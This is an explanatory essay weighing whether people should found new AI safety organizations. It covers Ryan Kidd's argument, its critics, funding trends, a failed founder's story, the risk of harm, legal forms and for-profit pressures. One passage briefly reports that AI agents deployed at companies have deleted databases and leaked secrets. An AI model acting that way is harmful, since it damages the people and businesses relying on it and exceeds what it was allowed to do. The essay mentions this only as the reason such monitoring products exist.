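# Founding new AI safety organizations: the case for and against

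## Does AI safety lack founders?

AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, which many people in the field take to include human extinction. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety researchers. The other organizations in the field are much smaller. Some do technical research, some test models for dangerous abilities or work on policy, and a good number mainly train people to work at the others. Many are charities with little to sell, so they depend on donors, especially Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker that probably supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money. Others are companies that raise money from investors.

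MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training program that comes up throughout the debate about founders, pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. According to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the program has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and plans to grow tenfold again.

A founder starts a charity or company and is responsible for its direction, staff and money. A field-builder provides training, workspace, funding or events that help others work on AI safety. Kidd is both. An incubator helps people find a co-founder and an idea and set up an organization, while an accelerator gives an existing young team money, advice and introductions for a few months, often in exchange for a share of the company. Donors usually ask a founder for a theory of change, a step-by-step explanation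 of how the work should reduce risk. They also care about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, grant or founder. If a MATS fellow would have found the same job anyway, MATS had little counterfactual impact on that career.

### Kidd's argument

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Kidd argues that the field neglects founders. He calls the post a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than he would like, declares a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and credits ChatGPT as coauthor. He has also advised Halcyon Futures, one of the incubators he recommends, since 2025.

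Kidd argues that founders have a multiplier effect. Someone who starts a research group or a training program creates a place where many people can work or learn, while a researcher adds one person's research. If the field has to grow quickly, Kidd reasons, it needs people who create that capacity more than it needs one more hire at an existing group.

Kidd gives two reasons why so few people found AI safety organizations. First, the people most alert to catastrophic risk from AI tend to be skeptical, cautious and drawn to theory, and he thinks those traits suit them poorly to seeking investors and releasing rough first versions of a product. Second, research jobs often bring more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers, so an ambitious newcomer does best by becoming a researcher. He traces these incentives to effective altruism and rationalism, the two movements that popularized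 AI safety. Their founders were largely academics and individual contributors at technology firms, and their members admire original thinking more than building and running teams. He complains that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a prominent podcast, almost never interviews safety founders outside research-heavy roles.

Kidd also puts some of the blame on funders. He says grantmakers have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately, while the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. He points to an influential 2022 memo that argued against mass recruitment because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd does not share that worry, and whether quality has fallen is a separate dispute. He grants that limiting an organization's growth can be right in a specific case, but says that seeing it happen makes would-be founders less confident that anyone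 will back an ambitious project.

Kidd argues that podcasts should interview founders and that career advisers should treat founding as a path in its own right. He thinks funders should publish calls for proposals explicitly for new organizations, with examples of what they want built. He also wants shared offices and training programs to hold events for aspiring founders and introduce them to mentors, grantmakers and investors. Kidd responds to the objection that great founders succeed without help by noting that the accelerator Y Combinator has produced some great startups, and that he himself would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. He responds to the objection that the field is short of good ideas by listing research directions that he thinks could absorb many more people, and adds that a shortage of ideas would itself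 be a reason to place more bets.

The evidence for the claim about status consists of conflicting personal accounts and opinions, and nobody offered pay figures or a survey. In the comments under the post, someone who helps lead Redwood Research, a technical research organization, agreed that many people in AI safety undervalue multiplier work and said that this makes hiring harder for MATS. A field-builder reported knowing several very competent "doers" who had turned away from the community for this reason. Neel, a MATS mentor, thought that founding an organization already carries high status, at least once the organization has some momentum. Another commenter doubted that founding was still undervalued, given how much had appeared in the field.

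Founders could also be undervalued without being scarce. Most of Kidd's post is about status. He addresses scarcity in a single clause, where he writes that "training programs and founders are the primary constraints" on growth. In a comment on another forum, he said that strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers constrain growth. He therefore treats founders as one of several bottlenecks.

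### The growth figures

Kidd supports that clause with numbers. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS grow 2.2 times a year and applications from would-be fellows 1.8 times, but "deployed research talent" grows only 1.25 times. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. A constant yearly factor, raised to the eighth power, gives the growth over that period:

| | Growth per year | Growth over 8 years | Years to grow tenfold |
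|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed research talent | 1.25× | about 6× | 10.3 |
| Needed for Kidd's lower target | 1.33× | 10× | 8 |
| Needed for Kidd's upper target | 1.78× | 100× | 4 |
| Fellow applications | 1.8× | about 110× | 3.9 |
| Mentor applications | 2.2× | about 550× | 2.9 |

At the present growth rate of 25% a year, the field would reach the lower target a little over two years late. The upper target would require much faster growth, since a hundredfold increase would take more than 20 years at this rate.

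These inputs are uncertain. The talent figure appears in a sentence about MATS, and Kidd does not say whether it counts MATS alumni or the whole field. The application figures have also changed. In the original post, mentor applications grew by a factor of 1.5 a year and scholar applications grew faster, but in the edited version mentor applications grew faster. This matters for the diagnosis because many people in the field name mentorship as the bottleneck. If mentor applications more than double every year and MATS accepts only 27% of mentor applicants (its rate for the winter 2026 program), then either most applicants are not good enough or MATS is short of places and money.

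More importantly, a gap between applications and jobs does not show who should close it. Existing organizations could hire faster, or MATS could take more fellows. Applications also overstate the supply of people, since the same person can apply to several programs and many applicants would not qualify anywhere. If Kidd's figures are right, they do show that interest in the field is outpacing its capacity.

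### Unused talent, then and now

Before Kidd's post, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) raised the same worry in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, arguing that existing organizations could not absorb the people who wanted to work on the problem. He called the piece "certainly biased" because he had just founded Apollo Research. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as much talent as positions, based on Apollo's first hiring round and the good people he saw turned away elsewhere. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher figure counted those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method for this estimate.

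Hobbhahn thought that little would be lost if a new organization failed. Many of the people it hired would otherwise contribute nothing to safety or would join teams that make AI more capable, and if it folded they could apply elsewhere with more experience. He also addressed other bottlenecks that people had suggested to him. He replied that a junior group without a research agenda can spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas later. As for a shortage of mentors, he replied that every senior person started out junior, and that many capable mentors work at large companies where they teach few newcomers. He had worried about operations (finance, hiring, contracts and the like) before he started Apollo, but no longer did, because plenty of good people wanted those jobs.

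Hobbhahn also made a growth calculation, which he labeled speculative and which is in tension with Kidd's. He supposed that solving alignment might be about as hard as the Manhattan or Apollo projects, which employed 130,000 and 400,000 people. He put the field at 100 to 500 full-time staff, so it would need to grow about a thousandfold. He believed that a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would probably require more organizations. Tenfold growth every four years is a hundredfold in eight, which is the top of Kidd's range, so on Hobbhahn's guess the field could meet even Kidd's upper target without a wave of new founders. The case for new founders is strongest for people who expect transformative AI very soon and want the field to more than triple every year.

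Three years later, part of Hobbhahn's picture still holds. About 20 research fellowships now train newcomers and expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Yet many fellowships leave places unfilled, which would be surprising if there were a large surplus of people they consider qualified. They may be overlooking qualified applicants, since reviewers facing thousands of applications spend little time on each. Or most of the surplus may be people who need mentorship first, whom Hobbhahn included in his higher figure. Employers report that senior researchers who could mentor them are hard to find.

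His optimism about operations has not held up. Only about seven fellowships train people for work other than research, and together they take around 300 fellows a year. Advertisements for generalists, such as program managers, operators and chiefs of staff, often draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five candidates who meet the core requirements of competence, commitment and knowledge of the field. These estimates come mostly from people who run training programs, who have a stake in the answer, but they match what employers say about senior operations staff.

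If generalists are scarce, good founders probably are too, because someone who can run a program without much supervision is close to being able to start one. But this shortage also makes new organizations harder to staff, since each needs its own head of operations and its own experienced researchers. Twenty new organizations of five people need more of both than two existing organizations that each add fifty people.

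There is little direct evidence about founders. No incubator seems to have published figures showing that it lacks promising applicants, and Kidd says that one of them, Catalyze Impact, has received "tons of applications from researchers." He also says that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, although he encouraged them only by giving a short talk in each program and inviting interested people to chat. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors judged 16% of the scholars they evaluated capable of founding a new AI safety organization within a year. The two percentages cover different groups and periods, so the gap between them means little, but they suggest that capable people do at least sometimes try to found organizations. A shortage of *good* founders is still quite possible, and these numbers would not reveal it.

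### Money and grantmakers

Funders' caution may have held founding back when Kidd wrote, but much of that caution has since eased. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Even allowing for multi-year grants and spending on computing, funding is growing far faster than Kidd's figure for people, 1.25 times a year.

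Coefficient Giving says promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. It also thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find such people. This is the best outside support for Kidd's view, because Coefficient Giving sees more proposals than any other organization. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organization, Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

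The same statement also contains evidence against a shortage of founders. Large sums are going to existing organizations, with more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones," and names its own staff time as the main limit on doing more. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety. When their time is the limit, another founder with a decent plan has to wait for a review, so the next useful recruit may be a grantmaker.

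Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce the wait for grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, but Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, and a founder without a reputation is unlikely to get a decision that quickly.

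### Objections from the comment thread

The sharpest criticism of Kidd came from Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. He agrees that many more people should found organizations but thinks Kidd's reasons are weak. He argued that headcount is the wrong goal. If the aim were simply to scale the field, people should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another large employer that can hire many people, but he expects the results at many of those places to be quite bad. He also objected to the comparison with AI companies growing two- to threefold a year, arguing that their growth is bad for the world and that safety is not in a hiring race with them.

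Kidd replied that a great founder would do at least as much for the growth of safety research by starting a research organization or training program as by taking a job at one of these employers. He agreed that the companies' growth was bad, but thought it would be worse if safety talent failed to keep up. This answers the narrow point about where a founder is most useful. It does not answer Habryka's main point, because growth rates cannot show that the additional work would be any good.

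Habryka also observed that the best organizations seemed to have founders who wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them, though even this is not a great predictor, he said. Kidd distinguished working out one's ideas from publishing them. He accepted that the founder of a research organization should often lead its papers, but held that field-building, advocacy and product companies can do without research skills. The commenter from Redwood found it less puzzling than Kidd did that chief executives spend time on research, since it is the main product of many of these organizations. Kidd's list of successful founders in research-heavy roles, which includes Hobbhahn, could show either that status pushes founders into research or that knowing the research made their organizations succeed.

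A commenter named Jeremy objected to Kidd's main argument, the multiplier effect. He thinks such effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate because recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier, useless one, and he considers this a particular danger with founders of new organizations. He gave MATS's choice of mentors as an example, but conceded that he had offered little argument and called MATS the most impressively run organization he had encountered. Kidd said that MATS defers a good deal to a committee of experts when choosing mentors, and that he disagrees with Jeremy about which problems are useless.

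From 2018 to 2020, another commenter helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, through workshops that he compares to MATS. The participant he most obviously influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it, but a few months later took a job at OpenAI making its systems more capable. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but he worries that recruiters change people's whole careers after a brief acquaintance and have almost no control over what those people do next. Kidd replied that, by his estimate, about 2% of MATS alumni work on AI capabilities at the leading companies, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies of some kind. Kidd and several of his critics disagree about what safety work inside such companies achieves, and so about whether the 22% should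 count in MATS's favor.

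## Deciding whether to start an organization or join one

Even people who want more AI safety organizations often advise against starting one. Hobbhahn wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that under normal circumstances it is much smarter to join an existing organization, get mentorship and help it grow. He argued for more organizations because he thought the circumstances were not normal, but he still expected that nearly everyone already working at an existing group should stay. So a would-be founder needs a reason their particular project requires a new organization.

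### Is anyone already working on the problem?

One commenter under Kidd's post agreed with him that the field undervalues building things, but thought the reason to found an organization is to work on a problem that everyone else is neglecting. Someone who wants to do standard evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) or standard interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) can join a group that already does them. The commenter saw little point in a fifth evaluations company and worried that the usual advice to founders encourages them to start one. Incubators, circulated pitches and calls for proposals mostly repeat what the field already believes. People usually neglect a problem because they haven't noticed it, so asking them won't reveal it.

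Kidd disagreed. He said that many funders and founders, himself included, have a long list of things they want someone to build, and that criticism of a pitch can expose gaps in the field. He counted only three or four decent-sized AI safety evaluation organizations, which he thought was very few for models this large and changeable. A new organization could specialize in a risk such as biological threats or the manipulation of people. He would not mind seeing twice as many groups like Apollo or MATS.

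Asking around is a good way to learn whether someone has already taken up an idea and how much work they are turning away, though it is probably a poor way to discover a problem that nobody has noticed. The backlog at existing groups may be the best available sign that there is room for another, since charities rarely have customers who show this by paying, as they would in an ordinary market. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for prospective founders strongly recommends talking to the people who might already be working on the problem, and suggests using an early exploratory grant to do it.

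### Would an existing team do it better?

Coefficient Giving warns founders that some projects fit better inside an existing organization, which may have expertise, relationships, a reputation or scarce resources that a new one lacks. Founders who decide this is true of their project can still ask Coefficient Giving to fund a new team at an existing organization.

*Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (Ozzie Gooen, 2023) gives the fullest account of what a field loses by splitting into many small groups. It covers effective altruism as a whole, and Gooen says he wrote it fairly quickly. Each new group has to find accountants and lawyers and set up payroll and security, which took Gooen months at his own two-person organization. This duplicated work adds to the shortage of operations staff. Each group also needs a board, whose members usually do the job on the side with little training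 or oversight.

Senior staff are also harder to share among small organizations. A large organization can move a good manager to an urgent project within days. The head of a small one often holds the relationship with its main funder, so they cannot easily leave. An employee who wants to try different work has to resign and apply elsewhere, which Gooen says can take two to six months or more.

Small groups also compete for the same few donors. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, although AI safety has other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Gooen thinks this arrangement makes small groups slow to fail. A funder that turns a group down will politely suggest trying others, so the group spends months on another round or two of applications and sometimes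 survives as a shell. A larger organization could end a failing project quickly and give its staff other work.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much damage fragmentation does. The clearest example of a merger, planned for 1 July 2025, is between the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds. Their leaders wrote in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that adding grantmaking would help the Centre coordinate the wider movement. But neither is an AI safety research group, and both were already projects of the same parent charity. In 2026 EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017. About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to a successor focused on AI, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

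The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws, closed in 2025 after two years. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* gives lack of funding as the reason. A former staff member also blamed hasty hiring, disagreement about strategy, and funders' high standards for advocacy groups. That person knew of no other group drafting such ambitious legislation, so duplication does not explain this closure. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes an online directory with a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, but nobody seems to have used it to work out how many organizations close, or why.

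The case for separate teams is that they try more ideas and that existing teams grow slowly. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which announces the successor fund, argues that "what's scarce is organizations" because the field has many programs that train people and far fewer that help start places to employ them. The fund, which was seeking donations at the time, expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few big successes to justify the rest.

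A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had once favored expanding existing groups, then asked people who worked at them why they did not hire more. They said that scaling is harder than it looks. Large groups are difficult to manage and slow to change direction, and trouble in one project can hurt the reputation of the others. A reply to Gooen added that founders work far harder on something that feels like their own.

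Gooen accepts that donors can sensibly fund many small groups to find the few that should grow, but only if the donors state this plan at the start and quickly stop funding the rest. He did not think effective altruist funders were doing this. He also defends large organizations by noting that Apple gained more market value after 2005 than all of Y Combinator's startups combined. This is weak support because he picked, in hindsight, one of the most successful companies in history.

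Similarly, *tilmanr's Shortform* argues that new training programs would reach people who would never apply to MATS because they cannot relocate or do not see themselves as its target audience. Someone pointed out in reply that this is a benefit of variety and does not show that new programs are better than larger old ones.

The complaint about slow growth has weakened somewhat since 2023, because Coefficient Giving is now paying several established groups to expand quickly. The case for a separate organization is stronger when the work requires independence. Gooen's own list of good reasons to create a new nonprofit includes evaluating senior people or other organizations, and doing work that would expose a parent organization to serious legal or reputational risk. The first reason clearly applies to a group that audits AI companies.

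### Is this founder suited to it?

Coefficient Giving advises anyone who cannot give a project considerable time over the coming years to consider joining an existing team. It also warns that feedback is weak, because a charity has no revenue to show whether its work is succeeding and a company's revenue may not track its effect on risk. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka argues that the person in charge of an AI safety organization needs an independent understanding of the problem because market forces do not keep the organization on course. He wants would-be founders to demonstrate that understanding in public writing, or at least to spend a substantial period under a mentor who has done so. Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people try working together for half a year on independent funding and disband if it goes badly.

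Ronak Mehta's company, Coordinal Research, shows how many separate things a founder has to get right. Mehta left a machine-learning job in late 2024, after finishing MATS, and entered the incubator Catalyze Impact. He planned a platform for automated safety research. A researcher would ask it to replicate a paper's result with a small change, and it would set up a secure computing environment, write the code, run the experiments and return a report with a record of its work. Mehta expected AI to speed up research in any case and wanted safety research to benefit early.

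Mehta's first partnership ended in January 2025. He and a new co-founder, Jacques, then spent months on grant applications, all of which failed. In April, an investor who had earlier turned him down invested $125,000. Mehta estimates that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and the rest could not have paid two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Jacques left in October. Another co-founder joined in November and left in late January 2026.

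Mehta then made a last push, largely alone. In a month, he spent about $30,000 on computing and raised his system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend he showed the app to in February could not work out how to use it. By then Mehta was burned out, and he decided to stop unless someone funded him. Coefficient Giving considered a $1 million budget for a related project but declined in April, citing too little research experience, and the company is now dormant.

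Looking back in May 2026, Mehta thought that AI developers build most such tools by default, and faster than an outsider can. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had overtaken his early software. He would have spent the money sooner, pursued the benchmark results six to ten months earlier and not worked on the platform. He had kept his work to himself for too long while trying to do the jobs of manager, research engineer and infrastructure engineer at once. He also thought he should have ended both later partnerships sooner, or worked alone from the start. He suspected that small grants can do harm by keeping a founder going without paying for the work.

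He also regretted refusing to estimate how much his project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, since funders like such numbers. A commenter urged him to keep refusing, arguing that invented figures are too arbitrary to guide decisions.

This is one founder's account, so it is a weak basis for general rules. His pessimism about funding also predates Coefficient Giving's very large commitments of August 2026. But he suggests that the work may not have needed an organization, a possibility founders can easily overlook. Independent funding and a loose affiliation with an existing group would have spared him much of the administration.

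### Could the project do harm?

Cleo, another commenter under Kidd's post, argued that AI safety founders should be more risk-averse than ordinary founders. An investor can lose only the money invested but can gain many times that amount, so a portfolio of wild, unrelated bets can pay off even when most of them fail. But an AI safety project can harm the world as much as it might have helped, and funding many such projects does not cancel the damage.

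Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 8 units of harm. The founder could instead take a job worth 0.7 units.

| | Counting harm | Ignoring harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good (10% × 10) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Expected harm (5% × 8) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Value of the job given up | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Net result | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The founder should take the job, but someone who ignores the harm, as an investor may, would start the project. The calculation doesn't assume any aversion to risk, because it gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of good. The result is also fragile, since the project becomes the better choice if the chance of harm is below 3.75% or the chance of success is above 11%, and hardly anyone can estimate such chances that precisely.

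The unilateralist's curse can apply to founding a new organization. When several people can each launch a risky project on their own, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose ten people independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. A founder who finds a problem that nobody is working on should therefore ask whether others have considered working on it and decided against it.

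Kidd replied that most AI safety startups would struggle to do significant harm, because the whole economy is already pushing AI capabilities forward and a small group adds little. His exceptions were a new frontier AI company, a toxic advocacy group and perhaps companies that sell training tasks to AI developers. Hobbhahn had similarly guessed in 2023 that an organization with less than about $50 million could not train models close to the frontier. He still wanted new groups to estimate how much their results would help capabilities, consult trusted outsiders and be selective about what they publish.

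Kidd is probably right about most projects, and someone opening a shared office can assume the risk is near zero. But the exceptions could outweigh the rest. One reply to his post named the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI as the central examples of AI safety founders, and many people in the field blame those companies for speeding up the AI race. Advocacy can also backfire, for example by turning AI safety into a partisan issue.

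### Does growth weaken the field?

Some critics also fear that new organizations and programs will draw weaker people into the field and lower its standards. Kidd says he does not really understand this concern. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, grantmakers and selective programs such as MATS can reject them later, and forums can moderate more strictly. Most smart people do not work on AI safety yet, so growth need not lower the average. Even if it does, he expects the larger field to achieve more in total.

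Oliver Habryka, Kidd's main critic, thinks growth would damage the selection process. He argues that rejected applicants who believe they deserve the field's resources become adversaries and make almost every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, organized groups try to worsen the field's judgment so that they can get in. He likens the problem to a market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones stop paying for quality, and honest sellers leave. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants in his work selecting people, but said it might come with time.

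They then argued about MATS. Kidd said its bar had risen with every program for four years. Habryka thought it obvious that the median participant had got worse, and took Kidd's confidence as a sign that applicants had learned to game the selection process. Kidd then pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025 (about 7% of applicants who completed every stage).

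Kidd saw these figures as one sign among others that the program had become more selective. Habryka answered that his theory also predicts a falling acceptance rate, since a program under growing pressure from people trying to get in will reject more of them. Kidd agreed that the figures alone did not refute him. The number of people competing for each place rose nearly eightfold, but that does not show whether the selectors choose well. If they look for the wrong qualities, a larger pool will only give them more applicants who excel at those qualities.

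Kidd also reported rising mentor ratings, better job placements and higher scores on a coding test. Habryka cares little about extra coding skill and suspects the ratings rose because MATS had added mentors who mainly want that skill. He said that, at the end of the program, half of recent participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect and thought Habryka was seeing a shift from theoretical to experimental research.

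Simon Lermen, who attended the fourth and eighth MATS programs, holds a view between theirs. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, he writes that some people he met in the later program seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. He guesses that quality fell slightly, although the earlier program also had more people who were very incompetent. One commenter suggested that the early groups varied more and so produced more people at the very top. If a few exceptional researchers do most of the good, the average could rise while the program's impact fell. Ratings from the same mentors over several years would be better evidence than anything either side has offered.

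A founder who relies on MATS admission or coding scores when hiring will miss whatever those measures miss. Lermen suggests testing applicants on basic alignment questions without access to the internet or an AI model, though another commenter thought such questions would be easy to game.

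## Choosing a legal form and a source of money

A founder must choose who will pay for the work, and that choice usually determines the legal form. Donors mostly support nonprofits, while investors buy shares, which only a company can issue. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit.

The choice of legal form and funding depends first on whether a customer would pay more for work that reduced more risk. A customer might do so for software that catches dangerous behavior by AI agents. A group that proves theorems about future AI systems has no such customer and needs donors. Evaluators are harder to classify. An AI developer may pay an outside group to test a model, but the fee doesn't rise when the group finds something alarming, and the developer may hire a more lenient group next time.

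### What each form allows

A US nonprofit has no owners. It can charge customers and pay good salaries, but it must spend its money on its charitable purpose and cannot distribute profits. Its board can dismiss the founder. A donor has no vote but can decline to renew a grant, which often gives the donor as much power as a vote would. State attorneys general can also intervene. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes that structure as a safeguard against profit motives in developing powerful AI. Before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions, including a continuing role for a nonprofit foundation.

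A new project can also work under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that lends its legal status and holds the money. The sponsor's board then has final authority.

An ordinary company can sell shares to investors and give shares to staff. Shareholders elect the board, and the board can fire the founder. Founders usually control most of the votes at first, but each round of investment dilutes their share, and investors often negotiate board seats or a veto over major decisions.

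A public benefit corporation (PBC) has the same shares and board elections as an ordinary corporation. In Delaware, where many startups incorporate, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. This duty protects a board that turns down a profitable but harmful contract, but it does little to force a board to turn one down. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. A majority shareholder vote can also end the company's PBC status. A founder who wants stronger protection has to write it into the company's own rules.

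Changing form later is possible but awkward. Hobbhahn's evaluation group, Apollo Research, left its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC in January 2026. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take along, then paid the nonprofit that amount (Apollo Research, 2026). Luthien, a smaller group, converted to a for-profit while still waiting for the US tax authority to approve its charitable status. It did so because the accelerator it had joined accepts only for-profits and because grants moved too slowly.

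### Grants for founders

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, opened in September 2026 and offers three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and grow over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Start large with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organization |

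Founders can apply for their next grant before the current one runs out. Coefficient Giving suggests that a team making good progress might apply for seed money after three months. It wants budgets to include competitive salaries. It does not promise to answer every submission, and it automatically filters out proposals that its systems flag as AI-written.

Founders can get pre-seed grants before setting up a legal entity, so they can test whether customers exist before choosing a form. At the seed stage, they need an entity or a fiscal sponsor. Coefficient Giving will consider a public benefit corporation if that structure would make the work more effective, but it does not expect to fund other for-profits and warns that any for-profit grant takes longer. Its *About Project Tailwind* asks for "philanthropic founders" who will pursue social goods that markets won't provide.

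### Investors who say they want safety

The Safe AI Fund (SAIF) invests in young companies that build tools for AI safety and security. Its founder, Geoff Ralston, was president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston writes that SAIF's investments include Lucid Computing, which verifies where in the world an AI model is running; the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks.

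These companies vary a lot in how relevant their work is to catastrophic risk. Verifying where models run could help governments enforce an international agreement on AI. Protecting a small business from hackers is useful but has little connection to catastrophic risk. SAIF evidently defines safety broadly, so its funding is weak evidence that a company reduces extreme risks.

Juniper Ventures backs companies "working to make AI safe, secure and beneficial for humanity," and has invested in both Apollo and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Lionheart Ventures describes its aim as "the wise development of transformative technologies." Almost any AI company could claim to fit either description. A founder should ask such a fund which profitable companies it has turned down on safety grounds, and what it would do if a company it had backed began to neglect safety.

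### The case for profit

*The case for AGI safety products*, which Hobbhahn published alongside Apollo's conversion, argues that some tools can both make money and reduce the risks from AI systems able to automate safety research. Hobbhahn has a financial interest in this claim, since Apollo needs investors and customers who believe it. So does Ralston, whose fund earns money if its companies succeed.

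Capital is a large part of Hobbhahn's argument. He expects safety groups to run automated systems that design tests, attack models and monitor agents, and he guessed that this work could use $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027. He thinks investors generally move faster than donors. That advantage has since shrunk, at least for famous teams. Resolution, Irving's new organization, got its $160 million grant six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving.

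Companies can also offer shares to their staff. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms but says it won't match the equity at leading AI companies. A safety company can offer a chance of similar wealth, which may matter to someone leaving one of those companies.

Hobbhahn also values customer feedback. Companies that deploy AI agents already see them delete databases or leak secrets, and a supplier that monitors thousands of agents can learn from far more failures than a laboratory experiment would produce. He thinks people who care about extreme risks should build this market, because companies that care only about profit would enter it late and react only after disasters.

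Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that made people willing to do business online. Hobbhahn notes that security accounts for about 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could become similarly large. But a company buys cybersecurity largely because a breach would hurt it. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the supplier's customers, so buyers have too little reason to pay to prevent one. Liability law and insurance could partly correct this weak incentive, though no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Ralston himself says that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems.

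### How customers and investors change the work

Hobbhahn himself describes the dangers well. A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, who then ask for capability tests and RL environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by reward), which are more profitable. Or it might build a monitor that customers would rather use to improve their agents' performance. A company that finds too few buyers among AI developers might turn to ordinary businesses, whose problems have little to do with catastrophic risk.

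He worries about motivated reasoning, because each step has a plausible excuse. Selling RL environments could pay for more safety research, and building monitors for ordinary failures could teach the team to build better monitors in general. He admits it is very hard to tell when such arguments are true.

Investors add to the pressure because a venture fund earns most of its returns from a few companies that become enormous. It has little reason to fund an evaluation business that will stay small, even a useful one. Hobbhahn accepts that much good research could make a modest profit without attracting investors. He would place it in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a money-losing division of a larger organization. He also thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance should stay out of companies that need to sell a product.

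His case for profit assumes that today's tools will still work on much more powerful systems, and that the problems customers pay to solve are similar enough to the catastrophic ones. If either assumption is wrong, he says, commercial incentives pull a company towards less useful work. Someone who thinks AI safety needs a theoretical breakthrough should therefore reject his argument.

A commenter replied that successful startups often change direction, and that a founder could first build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. This could work, but the founder would have to persuade staff, customers and investors who depend on the first product to support something less profitable.

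### Four organizations compared

| | Resolution | Goodfire | Apollo | Mechanize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Nonprofit | PBC | PBC since 2026 | Private company |
| Income | One donor | Investors and customers | Investors, customers and some grants | Investors and sales to AI developers |
| Outside influence | Coefficient Giving, through further funding | Shareholders | Shareholders, with reserved board seats for independent directors | Shareholders and a few large customers |
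| Change so far | Too new to judge | More work on training models | New monitoring product; evaluations now second priority | None evident; it serves AI developers by design |

Resolution's grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so in practice the founders answer to one donor. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it could warn others if its research found only obstacles to alignment. It will still need those companies' goodwill because it wants access to their best models, and it expects them to demand strong security in return.

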